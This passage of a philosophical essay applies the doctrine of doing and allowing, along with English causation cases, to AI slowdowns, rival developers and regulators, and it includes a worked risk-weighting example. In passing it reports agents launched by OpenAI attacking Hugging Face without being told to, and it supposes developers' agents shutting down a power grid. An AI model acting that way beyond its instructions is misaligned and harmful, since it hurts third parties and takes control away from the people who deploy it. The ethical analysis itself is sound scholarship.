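Quinn and Bennett would object more deeply, because on their accounts a regulator's order does harm regardless of what people take for granted. The asymmetry therefore depends on Woollard's account, which one can reject. Even on that account, if Bostrom is anywhere near right about how many lives superintelligence could save, a long delay that merely allowed people to die for lack of cures would still need a very strong justification.

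### Machines that act on their own

The sequence from the company to the gas leak may look less clear if nobody told the agents to open the valve. Woollard discusses a similar difficulty in *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), her paper about driverless cars. She begins with an ordinary driver whose car skids into a pedestrian. We say he does harm, even if he is too frightened to move, because we treat the car as an extension of his body. By contrast, someone who watches a log roll towards his enemy and chooses not to stop it merely allows the injury, even though he wants it to happen.

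Nobody has quite the same relationship to a driverless car as a driver has to an ordinary one. Woollard argues that our existing concepts may not settle whether anyone counts as doing what the car does, and that we may need new conventions. We could treat the car's behaviour as that of someone connected with it, or treat the car as if it were an agent itself. She thinks either convention would be a legitimate extension of present practice, and that once people had established it, the rule against doing harm really would apply.

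Woollard thinks that some limits still apply in the meantime. In *Hospital Driverless Car*, a car is taking a passenger to hospital along a narrow road when it reaches a trapped pedestrian. If it stops, the delay will kill the passenger, and if it goes on, it will crush the pedestrian. Woollard thinks that the car must stop, as a human driver would have to, and that the simplest explanation is that going on would do harm. In a shorter piece, *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, she concludes that there must be some rule against self-driving cars doing harm, but that its precise form is still unsettled.

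The same uncertainty applies to AI agents. OpenAI launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it hadn't told them to attack. If we treat the agents like a driver's car, OpenAI carried out the attack. If we treat them like independent people, their decision might break the sequence between OpenAI's action and the harm, since Woollard sets aside harms that result entirely from somebody else's independent choice. Treating them as independent would be a bad convention, because a company could then avoid counting as doing harm by building systems that it controlled less. Woollard allows practical consequences like this to count as reasons for choosing one convention over another, so there is a good case for attributing what agents do to their developers.

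This qualifies the asymmetry but doesn't remove it. Who does harm can't depend on whether everybody launches AI agents, but it might depend on whose behaviour an agent's behaviour counts as, which is unsettled.

### Whether people take careful developers for granted

A slowdown could also remove a careful developer's lead. If the public took that lead for granted, its absence would be contrary to normal presuppositions, and a regulator who caused its absence might do harm even if nobody had a claim to the lead.

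There is little sign that people take the course of AI development for granted. Bostrom writes that it is unclear which company is ahead and that any lead is a few months. Normal presuppositions go without saying, but in 2026 executives and employees at the leading companies said a great deal about the dangers of their work.

The public may well make a more modest assumption, such as that an AI product on general sale won't help a stranger make a biological weapon. If so, the less careful developer upsets normal presuppositions when it leaves out ordinary safeguards. The missing safeguard could then be a link in a harmful sequence, as the missing brake cable is in *Brake Cable*. The public's assumption doesn't support the claim that a careful developer has to stay ahead.

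Expectations might change if careful companies led the industry for another twenty years and nothing terrible happened. Even so, Woollard's village example suggests that habit would not be enough when a protection depends on somebody else's resources. The man had made regular payments for a year, yet withdrawing his money still didn't count as doing harm, which is hard to explain if expectations alone made the difference.

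A convention could give people a claim to a company's help even where habit doesn't. Woollard argues that people need strong permission to refuse to let their own bodies be used to prevent harm, but that their permission to refuse the use of their other resources is much weaker and depends more on social conventions. She imagines that a society might allow empty driverless cars on the road only if their designers programmed them to minimise deaths, even when the car had not caused the danger. Similarly, a government could let companies sell powerful AI models only if they also scanned hospital software for flaws. Hospitals would then have a claim to the scans that didn't rest only on need, and a company that stopped them without permission would do harm. No such condition seems to exist yet for frontier AI companies.

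### When pauses become routine

The pauses of 2026 may also change what people consider normal. The first time a leading company delays a model, the delay makes news. If companies delayed every model by a couple of months, or Congress required them to, customers would plan for it, and a company that skipped the wait would be departing from usual practice.

Under Woollard's test, this change could make restraint less likely to count as doing harm, but not more likely. If anyone had begun to take the early arrival of new models for granted, routine pauses would weaken that assumption, so the lack of a model would be less likely to count as part of a harmful sequence. Such pauses would not excuse a company whose model killed people after a two-month wait.

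On this view, a government still cannot make a delay harmless by repeating it if people have a claim to what they lose, just as repetition makes no difference in the case of Blair's bombers. A regulator who shut down the hospitals' scanning service every spring would do harm each time.

Even where nobody has a claim, short delays can be a problem because they can add up to a very long one. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps deciding not to get into the cold water just yet. Each time the launch date arrives, people may postpone it again, and the new delay will seem normal because the previous one did. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

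Repeated pauses could also make pausing less normal. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may be less willing to accept one later, when it would do more good.

Whichever way habits develop, they are a poor guide to the harm a delay does. By the tenth postponement, hardly anyone would see the delay as a departure from the normal course of events, though just as many people would be dying of diseases that a finished model might have helped to cure. A government could partly guard against this by giving each pause an end date and justifying any extension anew, with an estimate of the lives likely to be lost and saved by waiting.

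## Harm done by another developer, and how much the classification decides

Suppose a careful developer slows down, a less careful rival releases a model with weak safeguards, and a criminal uses it to kill people. The deaths then depend on free choices by at least two other parties. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about when such choices relieve those who acted earlier of responsibility.

### Voluntary intervening acts

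In English law, a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act, is a later act that breaks the causal connection between an earlier act and a harm. In *Kennedy (No 2)*, a man supplied heroin to a drug user, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier had not caused the death, because the user was an informed adult who had chosen to inject the drug. The court relied on Hart and Honoré's view that a second person's act normally relieves the first person of responsibility if it is "free, deliberate, and informed" and the two are not working together.

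By that rule, the rival and the criminal are responsible for the deaths, not the careful developer. But *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the criminal courts, argues that the rule doesn't fit many decided cases. If a gunman hides behind a hostage and a police officer shoots the hostage by mistake, the gunman can be guilty of the killing even though the officer fired freely.

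The article prefers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's test. The more we could have expected the second person's behaviour, the less likely it is to break the causal connection. Feinberg also asked how strong a push the second person needed. In *Wallace*, a woman threw acid over her former lover, leaving him in constant pain, and he eventually chose euthanasia in Belgium. The article argues that she remained responsible for his death, because only the ruin of his life could have brought him to that choice. The jury was less sure and convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

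Feinberg's test gives a mixed result for a developer that slows down. Everyone expects the rival to carry on, which counts towards holding the developer responsible. But a rival that was already racing did not need prompting, and its own ambitions explain why it released the model. The second point seems weightier, because otherwise anybody who stopped competing with a reckless business would share the blame for whatever it did next.

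Intention can also keep a person responsible for harm when someone else's choice contributes to it. In *Field*, a man spent months secretly drugging and disorienting his victim, then encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky, hoping it would kill him. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction even though the victim knew what he was drinking. A developer that paused because it wanted its rival to cause a disaster would be in a similar position, but people who slow AI generally hope to prevent one.

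Criminal courts are also cautious about blaming people for what they failed to do. In *Broughton*, a man brought drugs to a festival for his girlfriend and didn't get help for hours after she reacted badly to them. An expert put her chance of survival with prompt treatment at 90 per cent, but the Court of Appeal overturned his manslaughter conviction because she might have died anyway. Nobody could show nearly as confidently that a careful developer would have prevented a particular attack by staying ahead. Moral judgements don't need proof to a criminal standard, but they do need some reason to think the slowdown mattered.

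### When responsibility reaches the enabler

Some philosophers suggest that the doctrine of doing and allowing doesn't cover harm that passes through another person's free choice. Quinn considered excluding harms "more directly traceable to the wrongful agency" of people closer to the event. MacAskill and Mogensen disagree in *The Paralysis Argument* (2019). They accept that we wouldn't normally say someone who orders a murder "killed" the victim, but they think this is mostly a fact about words. Foot had already remarked that having someone killed seems morally the same as killing him.

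MacAskill and Mogensen's case *Arms Trader* is close to the AI debate. A dictator wants to buy weapons from you, and you know he will use them to murder civilians. If you refuse, he will buy them from a less scrupulous competitor. They think you should refuse, and that the doctrine explains why. By selling, you would take an active part in the murders, even though the dictator freely commits them.

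A developer that slows its own work is more like the trader who refuses to sell, because it gives the rival nothing and the rival builds its own model. If the developer sold the rival its models as it withdrew, it would be more like the trader who sells, and the rival's free choice would do little to excuse it.

One-sided restriction is harder to classify. If a regulator closes a scanning service that was protecting hospitals, and criminals then attack the hospitals, the criminals' choice doesn't by itself break the connection between the closure and the harm. Similarly, if Bob takes the lock off Victor's front door and a burglar walks in, Bob can't excuse himself by saying that the burglar chose to enter, since the lock was there to guard against that choice.

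English law offers some support for this reply. In *Hughes*, an unlicensed driver was driving carefully when another driver, high on heroin, swerved into him and died. The Supreme Court held that the unlicensed driver had not caused the death. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains the decision by saying that people are responsible only for the kinds of risk that the rule they broke was meant to prevent. Burglary is the kind of risk that a lock is meant to prevent, so the regulator still did harm despite the criminals' choice, if the hospitals had a claim to the service. The rival's choice does make it even harder to say that she does harm by banning training, because no particular protection stood between the public and the rival.

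Under a joint slowdown, a developer that secretly continues development breaks its agreement and endangers the public, so most of the blame falls on it. The governments that made the agreement could still share some of the blame if they had no way of checking compliance, because cheating is very likely when developers gain from it and nobody is monitoring them.

### "If we stop, someone worse will do it"

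People who defend staying in the race often say that if they stopped, someone worse would do the same thing. This combines the claim that the harm would happen anyway with the claim that it would be worse if somebody else did it.

The case of Sassan shows why the first claim doesn't turn doing harm into allowing it. Sassan shoots Victor, whom a second assassin, Baxter, would otherwise have shot. In Howard-Snyder's version, Sassan could have turned his gun on Baxter instead. Most of the ways Sassan could have behaved would still have led to Victor's death, so Bennett's account implies that Sassan only allowed it.

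Bennett replied that we should ask why Victor died at that exact moment, since he might have died a little later if Sassan had hesitated. Howard-Snyder answered that we can change the story so that Baxter's shot would have killed Victor at the same moment. It also doesn't help to say that Sassan made sure Victor died from one bullet rather than another, because Baxter could have had a switch that fired Sassan's gun.

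In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard traces the problem to the "difference assumption", the idea that a person who does or allows harm must make the difference to whether it happens. She thinks the assumption is false. Suppose Baxter is about to shoot Victor from behind a bulletproof shield, so Sassan can't save Victor. Sassan still kills Victor if he shoots him, but not if he sits making a daisy chain while Baxter fires.

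Bennett's counting method can still be useful if we apply it to the agent's behaviour instead of the death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describe Woollard's suggestion that Bennett should ask whether most of the agent's options would have left the relevant fact about that behaviour unchanged. Most of Sassan's options would not have involved pulling the trigger, so on this test he does harm.

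The same reasoning applies to AI. If a careful developer's agents shut down a power grid and people die, the developer did not merely allow the deaths, even if a rival's agents would have shut down the grid a month later. The rival affects only what would have happened without the developer.

The second claim, that someone else would do worse, may still justify doing harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) describes an automated car that injures its driver, Bob, when leaving him to react would have led to a worse crash. The paper concludes that the manufacturer harmed Bob but could argue that the harm was justified. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) discusses Alice, who robs Bob of a dollar and so prevents Eve from robbing him of more. Her robbery harms him directly, even though he ends up better off. In another case, Alice shoots Bob because that is the only way to stop Eve from torturing him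 to death, and here the paper treats the overall effect as what matters most.

In all three cases, the person who suffers the smaller harm would otherwise have suffered the larger one. That would be roughly true of a catastrophe that killed everyone, but not of most harm from AI. If a careful developer's system kills a hundred people in one city and the developer's work saves two hundred in another, the hundred who died did not benefit from that work. The developer would have to justify killing some people to save others, which the doctrine makes difficult.

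The prediction about the rival also needs checking. Baxter's intentions are given in the story, but a real competitor may slow down when the leader does. If every company continues because it expects the others to, that expectation helps make itself true. A company that earns a lot by continuing also has a motive to believe that its competitors are worse.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a careful developer is deciding whether to slow down, and that each percentage is the chance of a catastrophe that would kill the same number of people.

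| | Risk from its own systems | Risk from other developers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| Slow down | 0% | 8% | 8% |

Slowing removes the developer's own 4 points of risk but adds 5 points from others, perhaps because a less careful company takes the lead. If we compare only the totals, the developer should continue.

Now suppose that done harm counts *w* times as much as allowed harm. The developer would do any harm its own systems caused, and it merely allows the 3 points that others create in either case. If it also merely allows the added 5 points, the scores are

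Continue: 4*w* + 3
Slow down: 3 + 5 = 8

Slowing has the lower score if 4*w* + 3 > 8, that is, if *w* > 1.25. Anyone who thinks that doing harm is at least one and a half times as hard to justify as allowing it should therefore slow down, even though slowing has the higher total risk.

If the added 5 points count as done, the scores are

Continue: 4*w* + 3
Slow down: 5*w* + 3

Continuing is then better for every positive *w*, because both options now involve doing harm and the developer should choose the one that does less harm. Changing the classification reverses the answer even though the risks stay the same. All the main accounts hold that a developer that postpones training merely allows harm, so the first calculation applies to ordinary self-restraint.

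A regulator faces a different calculation, because the careful developer's systems aren't hers. If she leaves the developer alone, she allows all 7 points. If she halts it and the added risk counts as allowed, she allows 8. Leaving it alone is better whatever the value of *w*, and the case against halting is stronger if the added risk counts as harm she does. With these figures, the doctrine gives the developer a reason to stop that the regulator doesn't have for halting it.

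The regulator would do better to bring the other developers into the slowdown. If a joint slowdown kept their risk at 3 per cent, the total would fall from 7 to 3, and slowing would be better for her and for the developer at any positive weight.

### Why a multiplier is a crude model

A multiplier treats a death as a worse outcome when somebody causes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn thought that the doctrine was about the strength of people's rights, not any extra badness in the outcome. People can waive their right not to be harmed, so if everyone exposed to the developer's 4 per cent risk had freely accepted it, the case for a high *w* would be much weaker, though the risk would be the same.

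A fixed multiplier also gives the distinction the same weight in every case. Kagan criticised a similar assumption, that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of each factor, and asked why the factors should add up and not combine in some other way. Kamm argues that a feature can matter differently in different contexts. So even if we could work out a value of *w* from cases about boulders, it might not apply to a small risk imposed on everybody alive.

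*Poisoner*, a case based on Nathan Hanna's work, shows that the model can give the wrong answer. This morning you put poison in a teapot, and five people will drink from it this afternoon unless you warn them. You can reach them only by driving along a narrow mountain path, where an innocent person lies unconscious. If you stay where you are, you will have killed five people, but if you drive over him and give the warning, you will have killed only one. According to the multiplier, you should therefore drive over him, but Hanna thinks you may not.

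The example also leaves out benefits, such as cures. MacAskill and Mogensen follow Kagan in arguing that the doctrine of doing and allowing can't by itself deal with benefits. In Foot's case *Rescue*, you can save five people from the tide only by driving over one person on the path. Driving on would do harm, but it would also actively save lives. To explain why driving on is wrong, we need the further principle that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to benefit people. The lives a new model would save therefore can't simply cancel an equal number that it would take.

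Ratios may still be useful when the numbers are very large. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism* says that killing one person to save three is wrong because the benefit is too small relative to the harm, but killing one to save billions is permissible. Many people who accept the doctrine would agree, and some people think the stakes in AI are that large.

### What a verdict of "allowing" leaves open

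If a developer only allows the harm that follows its slowdown, it may still have been wrong to slow down. Woollard argues that people have a duty to make large one-off sacrifices in emergencies, even when they would only be allowing harm. For example, you must save a drowning child even if you break your arm doing it, but not if you would die. Blair explains that this is compatible with the doctrine because such emergencies are so rare that your body still belongs to you in any meaningful sense, and the regular contributions Woollard requires are small enough to leave you in control of your money.

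Suppose a careful developer has paused, and a rival releases a model that criminals use that night to attack hospitals. If the careful developer's engineers can stop the attack, they are involved in an emergency, and the company should probably let them work on it even at great expense. It could do so without ending its pause, since the work doesn't require a more capable model.

A duty to stay ahead of every careless rival would be very different from a duty to make a one-off sacrifice or a small regular contribution, because it would have no end and would take up most of the company's resources. Even if a company wants to lead anyway, and so gives up nothing by leading, frontier training also puts other people at risk. Emergency duties require people to make sacrifices themselves, but the duty to save a drowning child doesn't allow you to drive a speedboat through a crowd of swimmers to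 reach him.

Woollard holds that allowing harm by acting needs more justification than allowing it by doing nothing. We can reflect this by giving the added 5 points a weight *v* between 1 and *w*. The developer should then slow down only if *w* is greater than 1.25*v*. If *v* is 1.5, for example, *w* must be greater than 1.875. The extra weight matters little when a developer puts off training, but more when it switches off a service that people are using. Barry and Øverland, who treat removing a barrier as enabling harm, could use the same formula.

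*Poisoner* raises a further difficulty. If you stay at home and don't warn the people who will drink the tea you poisoned, you don't kill anyone at that moment, but you let your earlier act become a killing. Hanna thinks this is worse than ordinary allowing. If you could either warn one victim or save five strangers from drowning, you would have to warn your victim.

A developer that has already released a dangerous model is in a similar position. It may stop training new models, but if it also stops fixing the old one, it is letting its own earlier act do harm. Charlotte Unruh argues that such cases are common when people are connected to a harm in more than one way, as with countries deciding what to do about their past carbon emissions. A leading developer that sped up its rivals and then leaves the race may also be connected to the harm in two ways.

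### When every option puts people at risk

Nobody knows all the consequences of slowing AI or of continuing. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that this kind of uncertainty is a problem for the doctrine itself.

They begin with a drive to the supermarket. It slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a delay of milliseconds can change which child they have. By their estimate, an act that affects 700,000 people's days has probably changed at least one conception. That child will affect others, and over the centuries the drive will lead to some fatal accidents and prevent others. You have no reason to expect it to cause more than it prevents, or fewer.

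Under the doctrine of doing and allowing, the lives saved don't make up for the deaths caused. MacAskill and Mogensen compare driving to the supermarket to rolling a pair of magic dice that will either save a life or kill someone, with about equal chances, and pay you a dollar. Rolling the dice seems wrong, so driving to the supermarket, or doing almost anything else, seems wrong too. They call this the paralysis argument. They don't think we should sit still, and offer the absurd conclusion as a reason to doubt the principles that lead to it.

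Woollard's test might seem to avoid the conclusion, because a chain that runs through centuries of accidents probably includes some non-substantial fact, such as the absence of a barrier. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the example of a machine that contains millions of unknown mechanisms. If you press its button and a man dies, you have killed him, even if you don't know what happened inside. This seems right, and it means a company can't escape the charge of doing harm just because nobody understands how its AI system produced the result.

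Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, answers the paralysis argument by assessing risk in advance. If an act raises nobody's risk of suffering harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. A trip to the supermarket is as likely to protect any particular person as to injure them, so the doctrine doesn't forbid it.

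This reply works well for the supermarket, but it is harder to apply to AI because we have to decide what to compare the risk with. In the worked example, continuing exposes people to a 7 per cent risk and slowing to an 8 per cent risk. If the danger is the same for everyone, continuing raises nobody's risk compared with slowing, so the special reason against doing harm disappears, *w* falls to 1, and the developer should continue. But continuing does raise everybody's risk compared with a world in which nobody builds such systems, and on that comparison *w* stays above 1. Choosing between the two comparisons reopens the dispute about the normal course of events.

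The danger is unlikely to be the same for everyone. A more capable model might make hospital patients safer while putting people who live near a chemical plant at greater risk. If continuing raises any group's risk, Unruh's exception doesn't apply to them, and the developer still needs a stronger justification for endangering those people.

MacAskill and Mogensen also doubt that lowering everyone's risk is enough to justify harming someone. In their case *Ambulance*, a community considers buying an ambulance with an on-board AI that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients inside. Everyone is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance lowers everyone's risk of death. They think it would still be wrong for the community to use it. Someone who agrees should also hesitate to let a careful developer add a risk of its own to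 reduce the total risk.

The comparison isn't exact, because the ambulance driver will deliberately drive at someone, whereas a developer hopes its systems won't hurt anybody. Vaccines can also kill a few of the people who take them while making everyone safer, and most of us accept them. But people usually choose to be vaccinated, and nobody has asked most people whether they accept the risks of frontier AI.

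The paralysis argument doesn't support pausing AI. If it rules out buying milk, it also rules out ordering a halt to training, which will affect millions of people in ways the regulator can't foresee. When every option puts people at risk, we can't follow the doctrine by choosing a harmless one. Unpredictable effects give us little help in choosing, so we have to compare the risks we can estimate and ask who would be doing the harm.

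Those risks may matter even if they are small. MacAskill and Mogensen point out that if we ignored every possibility below some fixed probability, we would treat a button that might kill one person the same as a button that might kill a million. They propose to avoid paralysis by accepting a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. Someone who accepted that duty would care less about whether a slowdown does harm or allows it, and more about its effects over centuries.

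### If the classification carries no weight

Consequentialists would set *w* to 1 from the start. In the worked example, they would tell the developer to continue, because 7 per cent is less than 8. They would also accept "someone worse will do it" as a good argument whenever it is true. They could still distrust companies that use it, since a company is likely to overestimate its own safety.

Bennett thought that we condemn killing more than letting die partly because killing is usually easier to avoid. If so, the distinction has no importance of its own. A developer could easily decide not to train a model, but might find it very difficult to protect the world from other developers' models. This difference would explain why we blame it more for harm done by its own systems, without assuming that doing harm is worse in itself than allowing it.

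Kamm offers a difficult case for this view. A runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander could turn it onto another track, where it would kill five others. If doing and allowing were equivalent, she could choose either, but it seems clear that she must not turn the trolley. Consequentialists can say that turning it would set a bad example or cause needless distress, but turning it would still seem wrong if nobody ever found out.

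People who accept the doctrine will often agree with consequentialists about AI. Suppose that *w* is 2 and that a developer who slowed down would merely allow the added risk from others. Both sides would tell it to slow down if slowing added less than 4 points of risk, and to continue if slowing added more than 8. They would disagree only between 4 and 8, and nobody can yet estimate the risks precisely enough to know whether a real developer is in that range.
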